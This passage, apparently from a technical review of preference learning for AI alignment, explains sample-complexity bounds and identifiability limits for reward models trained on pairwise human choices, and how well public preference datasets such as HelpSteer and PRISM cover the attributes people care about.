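| Predict choices | Passive | Upper bound: (d + log(1/δ))/ε comparisons suffice | Lower bound: exponentially many in 1/ε for some distributions. Upper bound: polynomially many for well-spread distributions |
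| Predict choices | Active | Upper bound: efficient methods exist | Upper bound: efficient methods exist under conditions on the noise |
| Recover weights | Passive | Impossible for some distributions, at any sample size | Upper bound: (d + log(1/δ))/ε² suffice if the noise has a suitable known form and Σ has no eigenvalue near zero |
| Recover weights | Active | Upper bound: d × log(√d/ε) suffice | Upper bound: polynomially many suffice |

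Passive prediction without noise is easy because each choice shows which side of a plane the true weights lie on, and learning such a plane is a standard problem in learning theory. Prediction here requires no condition on coverage, because a direction that is rare in the training pairs is equally rare in the test pairs, so errors there add little to the test error.

Recovering the weights from the same kind of data can be impossible. Ge and colleagues prove this with a distribution in which one response in every pair is better on every attribute. An annotator without noise always picks that response, whatever the non-negative weights are, so choices after the first add no information about the weights. A dataset that pairs a strong model's answers with a much weaker model's could come close to this.

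The negative result for prediction with noise is less worrying than it looks, because its proof uses a pair of responses so similar that annotators pick the better one barely more than half the time. If they pick it 50.1% of the time, establishing which response is better to within two standard errors takes about a million choices. But a reward model that ranks this pair wrongly has only a very small error in its estimate of the difference between them. The result applies to every noise distribution that is continuous at zero, including that of the Bradley–Terry model, but it is about the worst-case distribution of pairs. Ge and colleagues show that the problem becomes tractable when the pairs are well spread, which roughly means equal variance in every direction, thin tails and no excessive concentration at any point.

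Active sampling avoids the impossibility result for weights because the developer can ask questions whose answers are not obvious in advance. The method is a binary search in which each question is a pair whose feature difference splits the remaining range of possible weights roughly in half along one axis, and the answer eliminates one half. With 20 features, getting within 0.01 of the true weights takes about 170 questions without noise. With noise, the developer repeats each question and takes the majority answer. More repetitions are needed as the search narrows, because annotators are almost evenly split on the best remaining questions.

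The method also assumes that the developer can produce responses with any feature difference the search requires. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult for language models, where nobody can reliably write a response to match a given list of feature values. Their results for actively chosen pairs show how much the choice of pairs can matter in principle, but they don't give a realistic estimate of how many comparisons a reward model needs.

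### How noise can make the weights recoverable

Zhu and colleagues' bound implies that passive choices can determine the weights, but Ge and colleagues prove that they sometimes cannot. Both results hold because Zhu and colleagues assume noise of a known form, while Ge and colleagues assume no noise.

Consider two pairs with feature differences (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). The first response is better on both attributes each time, so an annotator without noise always picks it. The pairs nevertheless cover both directions, and the eigenvalues of Σ are about 0.6 and 0.4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the choice frequencies depend on the weights:

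| Weights | Share picking the first response, pair 1 | Share picking the first response, pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 69% | 57% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 63% | 63% |

The developer can convert each frequency into a score gap and solve two equations for the two weights. This works because many noisy choices show by how much a response tends to win, whereas a single choice shows only which response won. Ge and colleagues extended the positive result from logistic noise to a broader class of known noise distributions.

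The factor γ connects the two results. Multiplying the weights by 20 has the same effect as reducing the noise to a twentieth. Every frequency in the table above would then exceed 99%, and the developer would need a very large sample to detect the differences between them. As the noise goes to zero, γ does too, and the upper bound stops being useful.

Recovering the weights therefore requires more than a good Σ. Annotators must also disagree often enough for the size of a gap to affect their choices, and the developer must know how gaps translate into disagreement. A developer can check the first condition by having several people label the same pairs. The second requires an assumption about how people choose, and the logistic formula is popular mainly because it is convenient.

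### What changes for neural reward models

Zhu and colleagues' bound covers a neural reward model only if its features are fixed, as when a developer freezes a language model and trains one final layer on top. In that case, d is the number of features that feed into the final layer. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models this way on four public datasets, using a Llama model that supplies 4,096 features. For that many features, the best-case formula 4d/ε² gives about 410,000 comparisons to estimate the score gaps to within 0.2. They had only 10,000 per dataset, yet even their least accurate model ranked 74% of test pairs correctly. Ranking two responses takes less precision than estimating the gap between them, and most of the useful variation probably lies along far fewer than 4,096 directions.

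When the reward can be a curved function of the features, the guarantees become much weaker. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, analysed networks that map a fixed d-dimensional description of a response, called an embedding, to a score. They assumed that the true reward has smoothness β, which is roughly the number of times one can differentiate it, and that training gets close to the lowest loss the network can reach. As n grows, the predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones. The error, measured by a capped version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, shrinks in proportion to

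n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d))

apart from logarithmic factors and the depth of the network. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when fewer pairs have a near-certain winner. The scores also converge to the true reward, up to a constant that affects no choice.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar result for the scores themselves, whose squared error shrinks as n^(−β/(d+2β)), ignoring logarithmic factors. In both results, the dimension d appears in the exponent, so the error falls more slowly with additional data as d grows. For β = 2, and with α = 1 for Sun and colleagues, the bounds imply the following.

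| Dimension d | Data needed to halve the error: weighted sum | Bound of Sun and colleagues | Bound of Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 8 times | 64 times |
| 10 | 4 times | 128 times | 16,384 times |
| 100 | 4 times | about 5 × 10^15 times | about 2 × 10^31 times |

Embeddings usually have thousands of dimensions, and at that size these bounds guarantee little about a neural reward model's accuracy for any realistic number of comparisons. The actual error may be smaller, since these are upper bounds and neither paper proves a matching lower bound for comparisons. The bounds must also hold for every reward of a given smoothness, including ones that vary along all d dimensions at once. Human preferences are presumably simpler, but a developer cannot tell from these theorems how much simpler, or how many comparisons would be enough.

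Poor coverage is still a problem when the reward model is a neural network. Luo and colleagues treat responses as points in a graph and link those that annotators compared. Their error bound grows without limit as the graph nears splitting into unconnected parts. They note that a low prediction loss does not guarantee an accurate reward unless the comparisons meet a connectivity condition like this one. Their theory assumes a fixed list of possible responses, and the bound grows with the length of that list, so the theory is a poor fit for a language model's open-ended output.

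Pukdee and colleagues' bound applies to any class of score functions and doesn't require a fixed list. The mean squared error in the score gaps is at most a term that depends on the complexity of the class and the sample size, divided by the connectivity of the data. They tested the effect of connectivity with small two-layer networks and a known true reward, varying how the rejected responses were drawn. Connectivity was lower when the rejected responses were mostly very bad or mostly very good, and accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low. High connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, because the bound covers the hardest function in the class and the true reward may be easier.

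In another of their simulations, increasing the number of comparisons 1,024-fold, from 128 to 131,072, reduced the error in the learned scores only 2.4-fold, from 0.24 to 0.10. The error would have shrunk 32-fold if it had fallen in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, as it does for a weighted sum. Some of the remaining error may come from imperfect training rather than a shortage of information.

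Which pairs are best to compare depends on the aim. Close pairs help to measure how large a reward gap is. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward, because their bound on the error in a score gap has p(1 − p) in the denominator and so becomes very large when a choice is nearly certain. Responses with a large gap between them are easy to rank even with imprecise scores. Pukdee and colleagues find that larger gaps lead to more accurate rankings. Luo and colleagues show that clear preferences reduce *regret*, the reward lost by picking the response the model scores highest instead of the best one. In their simulations, making more of the choices ambiguous raised regret. A developer who wants to trade objectives off against one another needs to know the size of the gaps, and so has more use for close pairs.

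*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) gives a more favourable result for developers who can choose pairs as they learn. It proves an upper bound on regret for general classes of reward function, under which comparisons are as statistically efficient as direct observations of the reward. Its method selects pairs of responses that are likely to score well but differ enough to be informative. Low regret requires good estimates only for responses that might be among the best, so the result does not imply that the learner recovers the weights or scores poor responses accurately.

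Most developers train the whole network, so the comparisons shape the features as well as the final weights, which makes gaps in coverage harder to detect. If accuracy and detail rise together in every training pair, the network can merge them into a single feature. When the developer then computes Σ from the trained network's last layer, the merged feature varies widely and no eigenvalue is small, even though the data cannot separate the effect of accuracy from that of detail. Computing Σ from the language model's features before preference training avoids this problem, as long as those features already distinguish the two attributes.

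## What pairwise choices cannot reveal at any sample size

More comparisons make an estimate more precise only if annotators' choices depend on the quantity being estimated. A quantity is *identifiable* from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. In the short-against-long dataset, the weight on accuracy could not be identified from the pairs the developer had picked, but it could have been identified from other pairs. Some quantities cannot be identified from pairwise choices, whichever pairs the developer picks.

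Pairwise choices cannot reveal separate objective scores, for example. Suppose annotators compare three answers about the painkiller, and the developer wants to know how accurate and how cautious they find each one. The table gives two accounts of the annotators, with different objective scores and weights.

| Answer | Account 1: accuracy and caution, weighted 1/2 and 1/2 | Account 2: accuracy and caution, weighted 3/4 and 1/4 | Overall score in both accounts |
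|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 and 4 | 4 and 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 and 2 | 0 and 4 | 1 |

Under either account, 73% of annotators pick B over A, 73% pick A over C, and 88% pick B over C, so even a million more choices could not show which account is correct. But the accounts give different results once the developer changes the weights. If caution counts for 3/4 of the total, the best answer is B under account 1 and C under account 2.

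Even when a response's features are known, pairwise choices cannot determine separate scores for accuracy and caution. If a response has 20 known features and its overall score is a weighted sum of them, choices can determine the 20 weights. Separate accuracy and caution scores need 20 weights each, but the choices depend only on the weighted total of the two scores.

The problem does not arise if the developer already knows each response's objective scores and needs to learn only the weights, which is the familiar task of fitting a weighted sum. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) find that the number of choices needed for this task grows in proportion to the number of objectives. They describe their aim as recovering an unknown vector of rewards, but their proof takes the differences in objective scores as inputs.

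### Letting annotators answer "incomparable"

Each pair can reveal more if annotators aren't forced to choose. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let the annotator give one of four labels: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable. "Incomparable" means that each option is better than the other on some objective. People may also refuse to choose because a question is unclear, but Drago and colleagues set that case aside. Their theory covers sequences of actions in general, which include chatbot responses.

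Their model extends Bradley–Terry. Take the difference between two responses on each of m objectives. Let T be the sum of these differences, and let D be their spread, the square root of the sum of squared deviations from their mean. Each label gets a strength:

- first better: T/2
- second better: −T/2
- indifferent: a
- incomparable: b + gD

The probability of a label is proportional to e raised to its strength. The numbers a and b describe how readily the annotator uses the last two labels, and g is the annotator's sensitivity to conflict between objectives. With a = 0.5, b = −1 and g = 0.7, two objectives give these probabilities:

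| Differences in accuracy and caution | First better | Second better | Indifferent | Incomparable | First response's share of the clear choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 91% | under 1% | 7% | 2% | 99.8% |
| 3 and −3 | 9% | 9% | 15% | 66% | 50% |
| 0 and 0 | 25% | 25% | 41% | 9% | 50% |

The last column shows the forced-choice result expected under Bradley–Terry. This result is the same whether two responses are equally good or have large, opposite strengths. The four labels distinguish these cases.

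The extra label makes training harder. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex for a weighted-sum score, so any minimum that training finds is the best one. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no sensible four-label model has a loss that is convex in the differences. In the table, for example, "incomparable" has a probability of 66% when the differences are (3, −3) and when they are (−3, 3). If the loss were convex, the probability would also be at least 66% at the midpoint, (0, 0). But the model gives 9% there, where any sensible model should favour "indifferent". Training can therefore stop at a solution that is not the best. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues give a procedure that finds the best solution by solving a finite number of convex problems, but they leave three or more objectives open.

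### What the four labels determine

Drago and colleagues then assume that each objective score is a weighted sum of k known features and ask what unlimited four-label data would determine. The labels always determine the sum of the objective scores, which already includes the importance the annotator gives each objective, but they determine the separate scores less completely.

With two objectives, the developer can recover a pair of scores, but not which score belongs to which objective or how strongly the objectives conflict. Inspecting a few responses should show which score is which. The strength of the conflict remains ambiguous because doubling g and halving every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the developer has to assume a value for g. If the true differences are 4 in accuracy and 2 in caution, and the developer assumes twice the true g, the model learns 3.5 and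 2.5. The sum is still 6, but the spread falls from 2 to 1, so the objectives look more alike than they are.

With three objectives, infinitely many sets of scores fit the labels equally well, even if the developer knows g. This is because the model depends only on T and D, and rotating the three scores around the line where all three are equal changes neither. For example, if one response beats another by 3 on accuracy and ties on caution and clarity, the differences are (3, 0, 0). Rotating them by 180 degrees gives (−1, 2, 2), a response that is worse on accuracy and better on the other two. Both sets of differences have a sum of 3 and a spread of about 2.4, so every label has the same probability in both cases.

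Part of this ambiguity comes from the formula for the spread, which measures how unequal the differences are but not whether any are negative. An annotator who used "incomparable" only for mixed results would tend to label (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) differently, and a model built around that behaviour might recover more. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores signs, but they conjecture that four labels can identify only a limited number of objectives under any model.

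The ambiguity affects the policy when the developer weights the learned scores unequally. Equal weights are safe because the sum of the scores is known. But if the developer uses weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to emphasise accuracy, and the learned scores are half a turn away from the true ones, the policy is trained on true weights of 0.07, 0.47 and 0.47. Drago and colleagues guarantee that the resulting policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another, but it neglects accuracy. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would give accuracy a true weight of −0.13, which rewards the policy for inaccuracy. For weights that far from equal, the guarantee is only approximate, and for more than three objectives it becomes vacuous.

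Four-label data also have to cover more directions. For a single Bradley–Terry score, k feature differences that span the feature space are enough to determine the weights. Drago and colleagues' condition requires at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences, because the squared spread is a quadratic function of the features, with one coefficient for each feature and each pair of features. That is 210 differences instead of 20 for 20 features, and about 8.4 million for the 4,096 features of the Llama model that Pukdee and colleagues used. The condition also requires two differences that point in the same direction but have different lengths, so that the developer can separate a general tendency to answer "incomparable" from a reaction to conflict. The condition is sufficient, but with only two objectives, fewer differences might be enough.

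The finite-sample bound grows faster than the one for a single score. With N labelled pairs, the divergence between the true and learned label probabilities is at most of order

m^(3/2) × k × √(log(1/δ)/N)

times the sizes of the weights and features, ignoring logarithmic factors. Keeping the bound constant takes four times as many labels if the number of features doubles, and eight times as many if the number of objectives doubles. This assumes that training finds the best solution. If it stops at another local minimum, the bound gains a term proportional to how often annotators answer "incomparable", and that term does not shrink with more data. Since these are bounds on the label probabilities, they put no limit on the error in the separate objective scores.

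### What a split vote can mean

So far, all the annotators have shared one set of objective scores and weights. When their scores or weights differ, even a 50:50 vote is ambiguous. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three situations that produce the same anonymous votes.

| Situation | Two different annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, disagrees | Would decline to choose if allowed |
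|---|---|---|---|
| Each annotator's choice varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, and the form forces a guess | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer might average out the disagreement in the first situation, personalise the policy in the second, and ask a better question in the third. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices cannot show which situation holds. The ambiguity remains even when the vote is lopsided. If 70% pick A, between 0% and 60% of the answers could be forced guesses.

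Two additions to the data separate lasting disagreement from random variation and from a lack of preference. Asking the same annotators twice shows lasting disagreement, because the gap between the first two columns depends only on how much people's underlying preferences differ. Letting annotators abstain shows how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data, with 512 anonymous labels per question, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 labels with abstention. Real preference datasets rarely have more than a few labels per pair. The method also assumes that an annotator's second answer is independent of the first, given their underlying preference. Annotators who remember their first answer and repeat it would make random variation look like lasting disagreement.

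### The effect of pooling annotators who disagree

Standard training ignores these distinctions. It fits one score to everybody's choices and treats a vote close to 50:50 as a small score gap. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) examines what this does when annotators belong to types with different rewards. The paper analyses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which doesn't train a separate reward model, but the argument also applies to reward models.

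In one of their examples, three equally common types of reader judge short, medium and long summaries:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward. But two of the three types prefer medium to long, and two prefer medium to short, so medium wins 50.3% of its comparisons against each. A model trained on the pooled choices ranks medium first, because a choice records little about how strongly the type in the minority prefers the other length.

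With unlimited data, pooled training ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to an alternative drawn from the dataset. The ranking can therefore depend on which alternatives the developer sampled. In one example, two types of annotators disagree about two main responses. Raising a third response's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two, even with unlimited choices covering every pair.

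Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions to see how often real opinions would allow such reversals. Changing how often each answer option appeared as an alternative could change the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. The questions had a few fixed options, so the figures do not apply directly to chatbot responses.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no training method can, in general, recover the average reward from anonymous pairwise choices. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A by 1.5 points and 40% prefer B by 3.72 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the total vote is 50:50, although B's average reward is 0.59 higher. Swapping A and B leaves the vote at 50:50 but gives A the higher average.

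If two labels are linked to the same person, the developer can estimate how much people's rewards vary and approximately correct for it. Labels from every type of annotator allow a method that converges to the best policy for the average reward. Shirali and colleagues tested this on the HH-RLHF dataset, relabelled with three simulated types that preferred long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and the new method agreed on 93.9%. Pooling did limited damage in this test, but the loss depends on how strongly the types disagree.

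### Correlated preferences and best-of-three choices

Developers who want to personalise a policy, or show users several responses, need to know which preferences go together, such as how likely someone who likes one brief answer is to like another. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that pairwise choices cannot determine this.

In one model, each response i has a utility X_i that varies across people, and the utilities of n responses follow a joint normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ (this Σ is not the coverage matrix). Utilities can be correlated because people weight objectives differently. For example, two brief answers both do well with people who value brevity and badly with people who value detail.

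In the simplest case, μ = 0, so no response is better than another on average. The difference X_i − X_j is then normally distributed around zero, so every pairwise vote is 50:50 whatever the correlations are. Choices among three responses do depend on the correlations. Suppose A and B are brief answers and C is a detailed one, and all three utilities have the same variance, with C's independent of the other two.

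| Correlation between A and B | Every pairwise vote | A is best of three | B is best of three | C is best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 50:50 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 0 | 50:50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 50:50 | 28% | 28% | 45% |

C wins more often when A and B appeal to the same people, because those people's votes are split between A and B. C wins less often when A and B appeal to opposite groups, because nearly everyone then has a favourite in A or B.

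The problem remains when the means are non-zero. Pairwise votes among n responses give n(n − 1)/2 vote shares, but the model has n − 2 more free parameters than that, even after fixing the overall level and scale of the utilities. With three responses, there are four parameters and only three vote shares. Best-of-three choices add two independent shares, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these are enough to determine the parameters. The pairwise votes determine the size of each average difference relative to its variation across people, and the three-way choices then determine how the differences vary together. For longer lists, overlapping triples put all the estimates on a common scale.

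For n responses, their algorithm needs on the order of n²/ε² rankings of three responses to estimate every mean and covariance to within ε. A matching lower bound applies because each pair of responses must appear together about 1/ε² times. For 1,000 responses and an error of 0.1, that is around 100 million rankings, before constants and logarithmic factors. The upper bound also contains the factor γ^(−24), where γ is the probability of the least likely order of any three responses. Three responses have six possible orders, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10^18. The theorem shows how the requirement scales, but it doesn't give a usable sample size. Like the bound of Luo and colleagues, it assumes a fixed list of responses.

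The experiments used people's preferences about sushi, jokes and films. Each model predicted a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. Three-way training raised the median accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points over the same correlated model trained on pairs. On films with at least 150,000 Netflix ratings each, it rose from 56% to 61%. But a simple model without correlations also reached 61% on those films, and three-way training didn't beat it by more than 2 points on any dataset. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the small gain to large average differences between items, which predict most choices without the correlations. In simulated data with strong correlations and no average differences, three-way training reached 79%, while pairwise training stayed at 50%.

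The correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. For the best menu of two kinds of sushi, the simple model picked two kinds of tuna, which tend to please the same people. The model trained on three-way choices replaced one of them with sea urchin, which some people love and others dislike, and which appeals to people who like tuna less.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that training on data from people with different preferences requires more than binary comparisons.

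### When the overall score is enough

A developer may not need any of the missing quantities. The overall score is sufficient if annotators share one set of objective weights and the developer wants a single policy that follows them. The two accounts of the painkiller answers differ on accuracy and caution, but B is best under both. In Drago and colleagues' result, the policy that is best for the sum is also the same under every set of scores that fits the labels.

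This reply depends on both conditions. A developer who later wants a more cautious policy needs the separate scores. When annotators weight the objectives differently, pooling their choices gives the Borda ranking, which can differ from the ranking by average reward. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes the usual single reward model as a "majoritarian compromise" between people with different weights.

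### Ensembles that reproduce the disagreement

Another reply is to match the votes instead of trying to recover individual preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models and give each a weight. They call the ensemble *pairwise calibrated* if the weighted share of models that score one response above another equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, models with 70% of the weight should score A higher.

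A small ensemble of reward functions can come close to perfect calibration. If a developer could draw k annotators at random and copy their reward functions exactly, the expected squared error in any predicted vote share would be at most 1/(4k), or 0.01 for 25 annotators. Halpern and colleagues use a sampling argument to prove that an ensemble of order 1/ε reward functions can achieve an average squared error of ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general unless P = NP, even for one prompt with known vote shares. Halpern and colleagues instead train reward models one at a time, each on the error that the previous ones left.

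They tested this on four datasets with several labels per pair. The labels came from human annotators in three datasets and from model-based scores in the fourth. Ensembles of two to four models often matched the vote shares better than any single reward function could if it always chose the higher-scoring response. This baseline is weak because such a function predicts a share of 0% or 100% for every pair. A single Bradley–Terry model can predict shares in between, such as 70%, but the comparison excluded such predictions.

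Even exact pairwise vote shares do not determine the joint distribution of preferences. Suppose half the models in one ensemble rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second ensemble, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Both ensembles predict a 50:50 vote on every pair, but the first predicts that half the population likes A best and nobody likes B best, while the second predicts that half likes B best and nobody likes A best. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and note that capturing preferences over sets of more than two responses would require rankings or best-of-several choices.

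Their ensembles are still useful for showing users a range of answers or preserving some of the variety that a single reward model removes. They are weaker evidence of which groups of people exist, since very different populations could have produced the same votes.

### Stating the objective weights in the question

A developer who needs separate objective scores can also change the question. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, collect each comparison under stated objective weights. The annotator might have to choose between two answers on the assumption that accuracy counts for 1/4 and caution for 3/4. Each record then contains the two options, the weights w and the choice, and the model is

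P(first over second, given w) = σ(wᵀ(r(first) − r(second)))

where r is a vector with one score per objective.

This separates the two accounts of the painkiller answers. With caution weighted at 3/4, B beats C by 2 points under account 1 and loses by 2 points under account 2, so the predicted share for B is 88% under account 1 and 12% under account 2. Two different weightings give two equations for the two unknown differences. In general, m objectives need m linearly independent weightings. The simplest option is to put all the weight on one objective at a time, which means collecting a separate label for each objective.

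Mu and colleagues prove that comparisons made under stated weights can identify every Pareto-optimal policy, assuming a teacher who can consistently compare any two options under any weights. In their experiments, the teacher was a program that computed each answer from the task's true reward. Policies trained on these answers performed about as well as policies trained on the true reward, both on standard benchmarks and in simulations of energy storage and motorway driving. The experiments confirm that the method works when the answers follow the stated weights, but they did not test it with human answers.

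Annotators might find it hard to ignore their own priorities. Suppose they apply weights halfway between the stated ones and their own. Because the stated weights sum to one, the model can fit these answers perfectly with the wrong scores. Its accuracy score is then the average of the true accuracy score and the annotators' own overall score, and its caution score is distorted in the same way. The developer could not detect this by testing the model on more answers of the same kind, because the model would predict those correctly too. The developer could instead include pairs known to be equal in accuracy, put all the stated weight on accuracy, and see whether annotators still favour the response they like better overall.

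## What existing preference datasets cover

How much these limits matter depends on the pairs developers have collected. In many of the public datasets researchers have measured, good qualities tend to occur together, and the responses in a pair are often too similar to show what annotators care about.

### Attributes that rise and fall together

Some of the most detailed ratings come from the chip-maker NVIDIA. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had one language model write four responses to each of about 10,000 prompts. A pool of about 200 annotators rated the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A year later, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, paired responses from two different sources and had at least three people rate each one. Both papers give each attribute's correlation with helpfulness:

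| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

In HelpSteer, correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness (the square of their correlation). All four attributes together account for 73.0%, so the other three add only 0.3 percentage points.

If the within-pair differences in helpfulness and correctness also had a correlation of 0.943, the eigenvalue ratio would be about 34. Estimating the difference between the two weights would then take about 34 times as many comparisons as estimating their sum with the same precision. HelpSteer's correlation gives a ratio of about 13. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* also has a formula for how often two normally distributed differences have opposite signs. By that formula, at a correlation of 0.943,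 the more correct response would be the less helpful one in about 11% of pairs, or some 1,150 of HelpSteer2's 10,681. Estimates that depend on so few pairs are sensitive to outliers, according to the same paper.

These calculations are only illustrative because NVIDIA's correlations are between ratings of single responses. A hard prompt can lower both ratings for every response to it, which raises the correlation across the dataset but cancels out when comparing two responses to the same prompt. If half the variance in each rating came from this effect, the correlation within pairs would be 0.886 and the ratio about 17. The within-pair correlation could also be higher than 0.943 if prompts affect the two ratings differently.

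The correlation between helpfulness and correctness may have risen from 0.853 to 0.943 for several reasons. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that stronger models now write coherently almost every time (the average coherence rating is 3.64 out of 4), so correctness determines how helpful a response is. But they also kept only the three ratings in closest agreement for each response, and less noisy ratings correlate more strongly. Helpfulness is also an overall judgement, so part of the correlation exists because people find correct answers helpful. The correlation becomes a coverage problem when a developer treats helpfulness and correctness as separate objectives, as in ArmoRM.

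Verbosity is easier to separate in HelpSteer2. Given the correlations in the table, verbosity's correlation with correctness is between −0.28 and 0.39, so the eigenvalue ratio for those two attributes is at most about 2.3. The team deliberately varied the responses by using several generations of models and asking for randomly chosen attribute levels in some responses.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators compared paired responses directly, judging which was better overall and by how much. The strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. The team then excluded pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, along with the 22% whose votes averaged out to no preference, leaving 7,118 pairs. This made the labels more reliable but may have removed useful pairs. Annotators are likely to disagree when each response is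 better in some respect, and those are the pairs that show how people trade one attribute off against another.

*PersonaFeedback* (2025) describes a benchmark of human choices between personalised responses, for which a reward model predicted scores on the five HelpSteer2 attributes. On questions specific to a user, the chosen response had the higher predicted score 68% to 70% of the time for each attribute, so it is impossible to tell from these choices alone whether people wanted correctness or verbosity. This evidence is indirect because the scores came from a model, which may have failed to separate attributes that human raters would have kept apart.

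Newer datasets show a similar pattern, though usually a weaker one. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) reports ratings of 776 conversations with seven audio language models. Correlations among understanding, naturalness, quality and effectiveness range from 0.52 to 0.79. Averaging the ratings for each model raises the correlations to between 0.95 and 0.99, and raises the eigenvalue ratio for quality and effectiveness from about 9 to about 140.

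Seven models are too few for precise figures, but *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) also found strong correlations across 21 models. It reanalysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which about 1,500 people wrote their own prompts and rated up to four responses to each. Models that people perceived as strong on one of seven attributes tended to be strong on the others. Pairing a strong model with a weak one will therefore often produce the one-sided pairs in Ge and colleagues' impossibility proof.

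Attributes do not always correlate this strongly. *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025) describes a dataset that scores each step taken by a software agent on five dimensions, including helpfulness and coherence. All correlations between the dimensions are below 0.47. The paper calls the dimensions independent, which is too strong, but correlations this low keep the eigenvalue ratio for any two dimensions below 2.8.

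### Candidate responses that are too alike

Annotators can choose only among the responses they see. Some people who tell a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate responses are secular, an annotator's choice between them doesn't show which kind they prefer.

This example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study of how often candidates lack such variety. The study used two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational values (reason, openness to social change). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy, tolerance, participation).

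The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a gift idea for a five-year-old niece, and picked the best of four responses. One response was the default answer from the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers selected the other three to vary along one dimension of values, with one at each end and one balanced. The two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions accounted for 70% of the prompts. On each dimension, a choice counted as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a person's score was the average of their choices.

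Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts 20 times each. GPT-4o judged where each answer fell relative to the balanced response. On the responses that the researchers had also labelled, GPT-4o matched their labels 80% to 91% of the time.

In every country, people's scores varied widely on both dimensions. The models' scores in English fell almost entirely in the secular-rational, self-expression corner. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41% of people scored within the models' range, meaning at or above the lowest model score on each dimension. The models' answers varied somewhat more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

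The main analysis leaves out every choice of Llama's default answer, because the default usually gave participants a second option at the same end of the scale. The result therefore doesn't mean that 59% of people dislike what chatbots write. Americans picked the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Including these choices shifts people's scores towards self-expression, but many people in every country remain on the survival side, and scores on the traditional dimension stay balanced. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the exact share may have changed.

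A more direct measurement for preference data is how often a set of four candidates includes each kind of response. On average across the models, only 15% of sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help.

A rough estimate of directional coverage assumes that every response has the same independent chance of being traditional. If 15% of sets contain a traditional response, that chance is about 4%, and only about 8% of pairs contrast a traditional response with another kind. At that rate, a developer would have to sample about 23 responses per prompt for 60% of sets to include a traditional one.

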